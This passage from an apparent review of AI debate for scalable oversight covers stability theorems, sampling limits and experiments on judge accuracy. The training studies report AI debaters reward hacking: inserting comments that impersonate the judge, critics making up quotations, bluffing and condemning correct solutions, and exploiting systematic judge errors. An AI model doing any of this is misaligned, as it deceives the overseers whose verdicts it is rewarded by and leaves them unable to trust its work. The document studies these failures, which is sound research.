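That result has two limitations. First, Bob's work includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims at each step. This factor is over a billion for ten sub-claims, so each claim has to split into only a few parts. Second, the proof builds Bob's strategy with a procedure that repeatedly consults the true answers, which would take an impossible amount of computation. The proof shows that a good strategy of limited size exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

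#### Why the argument has to be stable

The same tactic can help a dishonest Bob. Suppose Alice makes a true claim that holds only if all 1,000 of its sub-claims are true. Bob can give the main claim a probability of zero, say that exactly one sub-claim is false, and give each sub-claim a probability of 99.9%. Alice knows that each sub-claim is true, but she can win only 0.001 from him because his probability is so close to hers. That may be less than he saved by lying about the main claim.

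To rule this out, the theorem requires arguments to be ρ-stable. Suppose that each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are related to one another. In the example, ε is 0.001 and the conclusion is certainly wrong, so ρ has to be at least 1,000. (The earlier preprint had defined stability with conditional probabilities, which caused the error.)

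Alice can reliably win with a true claim only if she can find a stable way to break it down and can answer every sub-claim correctly. If her argument is unstable, she loses on average even when she is telling the truth. Bob's defence against false claims works whether or not the argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that their method "errs on the side of safety", and that this bias is unavoidable because the method cannot distinguish true from false arguments when they are unstable.

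In comments on the 2025 proposal, Barnes praised the technical work but said it should not much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are an obstacle. She and Christiano had originally asked how to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same, and rejecting both does not answer that question. The method also does not work for the physicist's intuition or the model that reads scans, because it requires a prover who can break their knowledge down into points people can judge.

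#### A guarantee about averages

With d rounds of splitting, an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. If she answers only 90% of questions correctly, a good Bob can limit her expected reward to about 90% of that amount. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice's minimum expected reward is 1/256, and always telling the truth earns her only about 0.0004 more than lying on a tenth of questions. Training would have to detect this small difference despite the noise in individual debates.

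The limit on Alice's reward applies to an average over the questions she faces, so the verdict on any particular claim could still be wrong. The limit also depends on Alice committing to a strategy first and Bob then finding a reply designed for it. Game theorists call the outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium. A Bob who does well against one Alice might lose to another, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob for several rounds for each round of Alice's training. Like the average error limit in the safety case, the limit on Alice's reward is a weaker guarantee than the certificate that Zhang and colleagues define.

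### Sampling instead of searching

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler method with a stronger guarantee. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random for the next round. After d rounds, a person judges the one remaining sub-claim.

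In their example, an AI has written a social science paper that relies on a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of the published papers in the field are correct and support it. Alice names two thirds of the papers as meeting both conditions. If there is in fact no such majority, she has wrongly counted at least one sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one at random from those she named, so his chance of picking a wrongly counted one is at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3), or 1/4. He doesn't need to suspect any particular paper.

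Now suppose Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption. If she is wrong about just one of them, she has no majority, and Bob has only a 1 in 50 chance of picking that paper.

The number that separates these cases is the fractional block sensitivity, ρ, which measures how easily a few wrong sub-claims can overturn a conclusion without anyone noticing. It is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. To calculate it, Bob gives every sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, and makes the total weight as small as he can under one condition:

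ρ = min Σ tᵢ, where every set of sub-claims that could overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1

Bob then picks sub-claims with probability proportional to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she got wrong form a set that overturns it, so their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of ρ. Bob's chance of picking one of them is then at least 1/ρ. The total ρ is also the smallest value for which the argument is ρ-stable.

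The weights need not be equal. Suppose 66 of 99 papers support Alice, so she loses her majority if 17 of them are wrong. Suppose her claim also requires one particular dataset to be genuine. Each supporting paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the dataset gets a weight of 1, which makes ρ about 4.9. Bob should therefore check the dataset about a fifth of the time. If he sampled the 67 points equally, he would check it only about 1 time in 67. The single-AI method in *How to Avoid Debate* relies on equal sampling, and Li and colleagues show that its robustness condition is a special case of low sensitivity.

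Alice may have to support each sub-claim with further sub-claims. If there are three levels and the sensitivity is 4 at each, Bob's random choices lead to a false point at the end with probability at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/64. Catching a lie takes on the order of 64 runs of the debate, and about 190 runs give a 95% chance of catching it. With 99 sub-claims at each level, checking the full argument would require judging 99³, or 970,299, points. If the sensitivity were 50 at each level, catching a lie would take on the order of 125,000 runs.

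This guarantee holds for each individual claim, whatever the other side does. An honest Alice with a low-sensitivity decomposition wins every run, and an honest Bob always has his 1-in-64 chance. Honesty is a dominant strategy for both, and Li and colleagues expect training to find dominant strategies much more easily than Stackelberg equilibria.

The calculation treats the person's verdict on the final point as correct by definition. If people wrongly rejected a true point one time in 100, an honest Alice would have about a 15% chance of getting through 190 runs without a loss. The judge could allow her a few losses, but a dishonest Alice might lose only about 1.6% of runs, so telling the two apart would take many more runs.

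The method also rejects some true claims. If the field is split 50 to 49, Alice is right about the majority but still loses because her claim is too sensitive. Li and colleagues defend this by arguing that people should be suspicious of any argument that depends on many fuzzy judgements and fails if one of them is wrong. That seems reasonable for a literature that is almost evenly split, where one misread paper could reverse the answer.

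### Why no amount of cleverness helps if people can only be asked

Li and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can do much better. In the proof, Bob and the judge act as a single checker who can see Alice's entire tree of sub-claims, talk to her as much as they like, and ask people m questions. If every step of the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, m must be of order ρᵈ.

To see why, suppose first that all of Alice's answers are true. Some set of points at the ends of the branches would overturn her conclusion if people judged them the other way, and with m questions, the checker has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of asking about any of them. Now suppose that people do judge exactly those points the other way. Alice's conclusion is now false, but she can present the same argument in the same words, and the checker will reach the same verdict unless it asks about one of the changed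 points. To keep both kinds of error at 5% or less, the checker needs at least 0.9 × ρᵈ questions, which is 58 for three levels with a sensitivity of 4.

The proof assumes that all the final questions are different, since otherwise one answer could settle many points at once. This assumption is harmless. The important assumption is that human judgement is a black box, so the checker can learn about it only by asking. A real opponent that is a language model has learned an enormous amount about human judgement in training, and may be able to guess which of Alice's points people would reject. The proof gives Bob no such knowledge. Li and colleagues leave open whether a better method could exploit Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

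Irving argues that if Bob is similar to Alice and can see her thoughts or her context, she should not be able to hide things from him. That would help Bob catch lies when Alice knows where they are, but in an obfuscated argument she doesn't know where the flaw is, so he can't find it in her thoughts.

The lower bound does not favour questioning a single AI over debate. *How to Avoid Debate* cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that, for much the same reason, a single AI cannot efficiently prove every computation that consults a black box. Hidden flaws are equally hard to find with both approaches unless the opponent can do better than sampling.

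### When every step has to hold

A derivation of n steps, all of which have to be right, has a sensitivity of n. One wrong step leaves the conclusion unsupported, and a random draw finds that step with probability 1/n. With 1,000 steps, catching a single error 95% of the time takes about 3,000 draws, so reading each step once would be quicker, as it was with the conference schedule.

Splitting the derivation into levels doesn't help either. In the debates of Irving and colleagues, Bob repeatedly chose which half of a computation to dispute. Both halves have to be right, so each split has a sensitivity of only 2. But a computation of 1,024 steps needs ten splits, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Those debates were short only because Bob could tell which half was wrong. If he has to guess, the whole saving disappears. (Doubly-efficient debate avoids the guessing by having the debaters work through the entire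 argument.)

Three separate derivations of the same result would not make Alice's errors easier to find by random checking either. Her conclusion would be unsupported only if all three contained an error, which may be much less likely than an error in one. But if each 1,000-step derivation contained one error, only 3 of the 3,000 steps would be wrong, and checking a random step would still find an error with probability 1/1,000.

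A formal proof can be rewritten so that any error spreads, which makes a flaw harder to hide. Suppose part of a proof consists of the three bits 1, 0, 1. Alice replaces them with seven entries, one for each possible group of positions, recording whether the bits in that group add up to an odd or an even number. If she changes one of the original bits, four of the seven entries change. For longer strings, the share is also just over half. If she changes only a few entries, they no longer fit the rest, since the entry for positions 1 and 2 together has to agree with the separate entries for 1 and 2. A checker can test this at random places.

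This code makes the proof far too long, but others lengthen it less. In the 1990s, Arora, Safra and other computer scientists proved the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"). Any formal proof can be rewritten, with only polynomial growth in length, so that a checker who reads a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is, will reject a false theorem at least half the time. In practice, a computer can also check every line of a formal proof.

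Rewriting works because the rules for a valid step are known exactly and can be turned into equations between the entries. There are no such equations for a person's verdict on whether a contract clause is clear or a study is sound. Checking the rewritten proof would also involve questions that nobody could answer directly. To say whether an odd number of 500 clauses are clear, a person would have to judge all 500, which would save the checker no work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out when they introduced doubly-efficient debate that the PCP theorem is false once the computation consults a black box. Li and colleagues write that using such techniques would require someone to "read the code" behind human judgement, which they think is implausible.

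A weaker substitute is to collect more evidence for each step, for example by asking several people. This can make the argument stable if their mistakes are independent. But UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies systematic human error as a weak point of debate. If everyone misreads a clause the same way, asking more people only makes the wrong answer look better supported. Irving adds that Alice has to know the answers to her sub-claims. Otherwise, she could always use algebra to rewrite her argument so that it appeared to have plenty of independent evidence, but both debaters might be unable to tell whether any of that evidence was correct.

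Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that relevant problems fall into two classes. Some depend precisely on every step, like mathematical proofs, and for these the debaters could supply proofs that a computer checks. Others depend on many pieces of noisy evidence, like much of empirical science, and these would be stable enough for debate. The difficult cases are arguments with both features. A legal opinion may depend on 30 inferences in a row, each a matter of judgement. A debate judge with enough time can read all 30. If there are 3,000, as there might be in an AI's analysis of a large company's contracts, she can neither read them all nor rely on a sample.

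### An experiment that would settle it

The theorems leave open whether an opponent as able as the author can do better than chance at finding a flaw that the author cannot locate. Irving wrote in 2025 that the experiments since the original report had been too underpowered to detect the problem. A direct test would use two copies of a strong model and a set of questions with known answers. One copy would build long arguments for false answers, using Barnes and Christiano's method. The other, trained as hard as possible for the task, would choose which half to attack at each split. The experimenters would have to find the flaw themselves by checking every step, which limits the length of the arguments but is feasible for a thousand steps.

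Ten splits narrow an argument of 1,024 steps to a single step. An opponent who picks the half containing the flaw 90% of the time would reach the flaw in 35% of debates, so seven debates would catch a false claim 95% of the time. The same assurance would take about 500 debates at 60% accuracy and about 3,000 at 50%, which is guessing. At that point the judge would do better to read the argument. If accuracy stayed near 90% as the arguments grew longer and the subjects changed, debate could certify explanations that sampling cannot. If it fell to 50%, debate could certify only explanations that have low sensitivity or are short enough to check in full.

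## Whether judges' verdicts follow the truth, before and after training

An opponent who finds the flaw in an argument still has to get the judge to see it. The theorems about debate don't cover this step, because they define the judge's final verdict as correct. Researchers can test whether verdicts are correct by using questions whose answers they know and the judges don't.

From 2022 to 2024, most experiments used comprehension questions about short stories. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer hard versions of these questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let the debaters read the story but kept it from the judge, and debate then worked better than consultancy. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words, from which debaters could show the judge certified quotations. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024),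 in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the story and found gains with language models as debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, included mathematics, coding and logic tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate did little better than consultancy on those tasks and did not consistently beat judges who answered without help. Part of the earlier success probably came from debaters passing on text that the judge lacked, which doesn't help a judge who can see the whole argument but can't tell whether it is right.

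### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied judges who could see everything. One AI, the proposer, answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A copy of it, the critic, read the answer and said whether it agreed. The two then argued for two rounds, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The researchers did not assign the models answers to defend in either version. Some earlier studies did, which can make consultancy look worse than it is.

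The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Programs could check every answer, so the researchers knew which verdicts were right. They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of two scores. The first is high if the judge accepts most correct answers and few wrong ones, and the second is high if the judge rejects most wrong answers and few correct ones. A judge who accepts everything gets zero for the second score, however many of the answers are correct.

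| Tasks | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate over consultancy (points of macro-F1) | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
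| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns cover only correct verdicts. Debate helped the first three judges and made no detectable difference to the other two. The first Qwen judge's gain fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions but was still statistically significant.

Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer. It did nothing in the other two, where critic and judge were about equally good. In all five pairs, the debating model found it easier to check an answer than to produce one. This is a common argument for using critics, but it is not enough for debate to help, because the critic also has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

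The judge also has to check what the critic says. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives an example in which the judge did this successfully. The problem was to construct a tree with n points whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program treated only totals below n as too small. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases supplied with the problem and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked it out again, tried a total of 3 with three points, where the minimum is 5, and rejected the program.

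In another example, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks in which the row for 0 relied on a special case that the program did not contain. The judge then dismissed the objection with high confidence. The transcript contained everything the judge needed, but the judge did not compare the critic's claim with the code.

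Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. In the three pairs that improved, the rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the rate of rejecting correct answers hardly changed. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. When the researchers removed them and showed the judge only the answer and the critic's opening speech, the verdict stayed the same in 94% to 99% of cases.

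Elasky and colleagues cannot separate the two conditions, because both held in three of the five pairs and both failed in the other two. The pairs that gained were also the most capable, so general ability might explain the pattern. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing both conditions on a small set of labelled examples before relying on a critic, but someone has to produce those labels, which is hardest for the tasks where people most need help. In the tree example, a single small case exposes the flaw. An obfuscated argument contains no flaw that the critic can point to, so these gains are little evidence that a critic would help with such arguments.

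### What people learn from a debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues collected 507 judgments from people for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. In the main experiment, participants chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate, and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each defending its assigned statement in three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

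Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028, so a change this large would be unlikely if debate had no effect). With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be due to chance.

The rise is good evidence that debate corrected more beliefs than it made wrong. It is weaker evidence that people who have read a debate can reliably pick the true statement. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and in a group that size 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started about ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. After the experiment the two groups were nine points apart, but with 92 people in one and about 80 in the other, that gap could also be due to chance.

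A further condition tested whether the benefit carried over to related questions. Suppose a participant thinks supersonic airliners never existed. She reads a debate about US policy in the 1970s, in which one side says the government restricted an existing market and the other says it only funded exploratory research. The researchers then ask her whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight that showed such aircraft were not feasible. If the debate has convinced her that the airliners existed, she should now think a commercial flight is more likely.

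Accuracy in this condition was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it. The p-value, corrected for the number of tests, was 1.0. Carro and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the benefit transfers, because people did almost as well on the related question as others did on the debated one. But the 95% interval for that difference runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the data are consistent with both full transfer and no transfer. The p-value of 1.0 doesn't show that debate had no effect either, because the before and after questions were different, which makes small changes harder to detect. Accuracy after the debate could also plausibly lie between 49% and 67%.

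Even a clear result would not show how much the participants had understood. Hills counts the ability to answer a related question as part of understanding. In this experiment, however, the researchers told each debater to argue in line with a general claim about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners existed. A participant who accepted the winning side's general claim could answer the related question without following any of the arguments for it.

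People were more often correct when they were confident, but they still made mistakes. In a larger pool of judgments made after debates, 61.3% were correct. Accepting only the judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 would raise this to 75%, but would exclude almost three quarters of the pool.

### AI judges and juries

The results for AI judges were mixed. When the judges had no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so they had less to gain than people did.

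The researchers also instructed models to hold a false general belief, so that they would imitate a person who starts out wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved under the same instructions, from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to give it up if the debate offered strong enough reasons. Some models may have followed the first instruction more closely.

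Adding judges could help if their mistakes are independent. Three judges who are each right 70% of the time would then reach a correct majority verdict 78% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 70% of the time. In the experiment with people, a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not raise accuracy further. Increasing the number of AI judges from three to seven made no reliable difference.

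*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures how strongly AI judges' errors correlate. In juries that used a single Qwen3 model, the correlation was at least 0.94 on one benchmark (1 would mean the judges always err together). For MiniMax models it was about 0.7. Juries that mixed models from different companies also did worse than independent judges would have.

Shared errors are especially dangerous in a debate because a debater can look for them. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), as cited by Carro and colleagues, that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win. On this view, the judge's accuracy on typical claims matters less than whether a debater can steer the debate towards a claim the judge gets wrong. If a judge misjudges 1% of the claims on which a debate might end, a dishonest debater who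 can choose among 1,000 such claims will have about ten that win, unless the opponent can steer the debate away from them. Voudouris and colleagues propose diverse juries, since a debater would then have to find a claim that most jurors get wrong.

### How training changes a judge's error rate

Training can teach a debater to exploit a judge's weaknesses even if the debater doesn't know them in advance. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. If the reward is a judge's approval, training reinforces whatever wins approval, including arguments that exploit the judge's mistakes. Researchers call this judge hacking.

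*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured how well judges' verdicts follow the truth in the simplest case, with no critic. Two small language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, learned to solve school arithmetic problems. Each judge was another AI that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and it did not change during training. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions at the start, then tracked how many wrong ones it accepted.

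| Judge | Size of the model in training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5 billion | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5 billion | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 billion | 16% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 billion | 22% | 54% |

The judges stayed the same during training, and only the wrong answers changed. One of these answers was to a problem in which Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The strongest of the four Qwen2.5 and Llama judges in the main experiments accepted this answer.

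Training did not clearly improve the model's accuracy on new problems in any of the twelve pairings of model and judge. With some weak judges accuracy fell sharply, in one case from 33% to 2% for the smaller model. Rewarding the larger model for correct answers raised its accuracy by about five percentage points, so a better reward could have helped it. The smaller model had no detectable gain even with correct labels. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) argues that training a model on its own verdicts fails in a similar way, because a judge that is shown an answer does not reliably detect whether that answer is correct.

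These results bear on the checks that Zhang and colleagues propose. A researcher who tested the Qwen2.5-7B judge before training might have found that it passed 16% of wrong answers. If the researcher had used that figure as an upper limit after training, it would have been too low by a factor of three.

### Training with an opponent

Debate is supposed to prevent this, because a critic trained alongside the proposer is rewarded for exposing whatever the proposer learns to exploit. An early test, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), found that such training made judges more accurate on questions about stories hidden from them. However, the researchers assigned the answers that the debaters had to defend.

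Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had their debaters solve problems themselves. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Under different instructions, the trained model plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who criticises it. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure results, except in one comparison run that rewarded Alice for being right.

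Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic who approved of her solution. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed in line with the truth for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak itself was only slightly higher:

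| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus recovered about 45% of the difference between rewarding approval and rewarding correct answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge this is overconfident, because their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the stability more important than the two extra points. On a task without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks, and so can't stop training then.

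In early runs without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long critiques. The researchers then limited him to 50, 100 or 150 words and took away reward if he went over. This stopped him from dominating the game, but a short limit also leaves less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think training by debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

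Bob earned reward only when the judge voted against Alice, so he ended up behaving much the same way whether he was told to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest evidence against her. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped and quibbled over the wording of problems. Early in training he often conceded that she was right, but by the end he rarely did.

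To test a weaker judge, the researchers switched off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. Bob now relied mostly on bluffing, even with his word limit. He made up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Giving Alice a rebuttal made the judge more reliable again and brought her accuracy close to its level with the normal judge, where a rebuttal had made no difference.

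This may explain why rebuttals added nothing in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. The critics in those experiments had not trained against the judge, so they had not learned to mislead it, and a good judge could check an honest objection without hearing a reply. A rebuttal is more useful when the critic has learned to make false objections that the judge can't easily recognise.

Kenton and colleagues also trained Bob with the correct labels while Alice's solutions stayed fixed. He learned reasonably well when they rewarded him for saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The researchers do not know whether the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or the judge changed its verdict too rarely. Either way, a critic may correctly identify a wrong answer and still fail to get the judge to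 reject it.

### Critics who learned spurious objections

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) also trained a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the weaker of their two judges was Llama 3.1 8B. With that judge, training with debate made the proposer more accurate than training with consultancy, but less accurate than training with rewards for correct answers.

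In debates with four turns, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In some debates it first agreed that the solution appeared correct, then declared it wrong in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge also became less accurate, but more slowly and less severely.

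The proposer kept improving even though the judge rejected most of its work, probably because training compares several attempts at the same problem. If the judge rejects 90% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones, correct solutions still get a higher average reward, so training favours them. Such a judge can help train a model to solve problems but is useless for certifying a solution, because it rejects most correct ones.

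The critic's tactics also change which guarantee fails. The judge accepted false answers (a failure of soundness) when Kenton and colleagues trained Alice alone, but rejected true ones (a failure of completeness) when Wells and colleagues added a critic. A developer who counted only the false answers the judge accepted might conclude that the critic had solved the problem.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their game. The critic gained only when the judge rejected a solution, got no reward for honesty, and always spoke last. But in the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, Bob had the same incentive and also spoke last, and the judge stayed reliable. Kenton and colleagues instead point to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems Wells and colleagues used, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it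 by cutting its reasoning short. Gemini still had a lot to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions.

Bob's word limit and the strength of the judge probably matter at least as much. Kenton and colleagues saw judge hacking in their early runs, before they introduced the limit, and saw Bob bluff when they weakened the judge. The two studies therefore agree more than their main results suggest, since both found that a critic rewarded for rejections learns to mislead the judge when it can. Testing the word limit on the Qwen and Llama models would show how much of the difference it explains. Wells and colleagues also report a single run of each kind, and say they worked harder on the debate instructions than on the consultancy instructions.

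Results also conflict on whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating many responses and keeping those that did best with the judge. More rounds of debate reduced judge hacking, but improving the critic along with the proposer worked no better than leaving the critic unchanged. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, an unchanged critic did no better than no critic. One possible reason for the difference is that picking the best of many responses can only select tactics the original model already uses occasionally. Training can gradually produce new tactics that an unchanged critic may be unable to answer.

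### Judges much weaker than the debaters

In most of these experiments the judge was only somewhat weaker than the debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens as the gap grows. They used Elo ratings, the system for ranking chess players, in which a player rated 400 points above another should score about ten points out of eleven. They gave AI models a rating for general ability and measured how well models of different ratings did as overseers, or against them, in four games. From the results they estimated how often oversight would succeed at a gap of 400 points in general ability:

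| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

These estimates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Debate did best by a wide margin, but it still failed almost half the time, and all four success rates fell further when the overseen systems were stronger. The estimates depend on curves fitted to games between existing models, so they give reason to expect trouble when the overseen system is much stronger than its overseer, but they don't measure future systems.

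Wang's experiments suggest that the gap between judge and model does not alone determine how well the judge resists being fooled. In one planned comparison, a judge with 3 billion parameters assessed a 0.5-billion model, and a judge with 7 billion assessed a 1.5-billion model. Training fooled the smaller judge 3.5 times sooner, even though it was further ahead of the model it assessed. Across all twelve pairings, the judges that were better at telling right from wrong at the start were fooled less deeply. Wang cautions that twelve pairings are too few to separate the effect of the judge's skill from that of the gap. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model in training, whereas scalable oversight concerns judges that are weaker than the model.

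Better tools and training for human judges might help even as AI systems become more capable, if the accuracy of verdicts depends mostly on the judge's own skill. But if it depends mostly on the gap in skill between the judge and the AI, AI progress would soon cancel out any such improvement, because people can't improve as fast as the models.

### What debate theory leaves out about learning

The theorems establish who wins when both debaters play perfectly against a known judge. During training, the debaters have to learn from the judge's verdicts which arguments work. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier theory largely ignores this learning process. In their model, questions arrive one at a time. A proposer answers each question and debates the answer with a responder, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters see the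 verdicts but never the true answers, and the aim is to keep the number of wrong answers small.

One of their examples shows how learning can go wrong even with a judge who makes no mistakes. The same yes-or-no question comes up in every round, and the proposer can support an answer with either of two arguments. The good argument leads the judge to the true answer whatever the responder says, while the bad one leads the judge to give whichever answer the responder names. If the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument, and the responder names the same answer, the judge gives that answer too. The proposer wins, so it has no incentive to change, and the mistake repeats in every round.

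The usual way of scoring debaters doesn't rule out the responder naming the proposer's answer, though doing so seems perverse. The score counts the rounds a debater loses in the worst case. Against a proposer who always has the true answer and the good argument, a responder loses every round whatever it does, so every strategy scores equally well. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the rounds the responder could have won. A responder with no avoidable losses will then contradict the proposer every time, and the expected number of mistakes in the example is at most 1.5, however many rounds there are.

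This change does not always work. In another example, two opposed debaters who follow the improved rule can still be wrong in half the rounds, while two who cooperate to find the truth are wrong at most once. Lechner and colleagues conclude that developers should explore training with cooperating debaters. But their cooperating debaters share the goal of making as few mistakes as possible. Debate uses opponents because a judge cannot assume that debaters have this goal, and the example does not show how to get them to cooperate honestly.

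They also examine debaters who do cooperate but whose judge is sometimes wrong. Let d be the number of mistakes the debaters would make with a perfect judge, and k the number of rounds in which the judge gives a wrong verdict. For every d, there are problems where the number of mistakes grows in proportion to d × k. With d equal to 10, for example, 100 wrong verdicts could lead to on the order of 1,000 wrong answers. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answer after each round, 100 wrong labels would cause not much more than 100 mistakes. The difference arises because the debaters never see the true answers, so they have much less information about which verdicts were wrong.

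Lechner and colleagues constructed these as worst cases, and the training runs at Google DeepMind show that a model can learn from an imperfect judge. But the theorem rules out a general argument that a judge who is right 99% of the time will produce a model that is right about as often.

### From an accuracy to a limit on errors

A soundness guarantee limits the chance of accepting each false claim, whatever the AI does. The 57.6% that people reached after reading a debate is an average over statements the researchers chose, and it combines errors on true and false claims. The gains that Elasky and colleagues found, and most of the results from the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, come from models that were trying to solve the problem rather than convince the judge of a wrong answer. The 74.7% in the training study measures how often Alice's answers were right, not how often the judge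 accepted her wrong answers.

Kenton and colleagues came closer to attacking the judge by instructing Alice to give wrong answers. During training she stopped following the instruction and solved the problems correctly, because that was an easier way to win. This is encouraging for debate as a training method, but it is too weak a test of soundness because Alice was free to stop lying.

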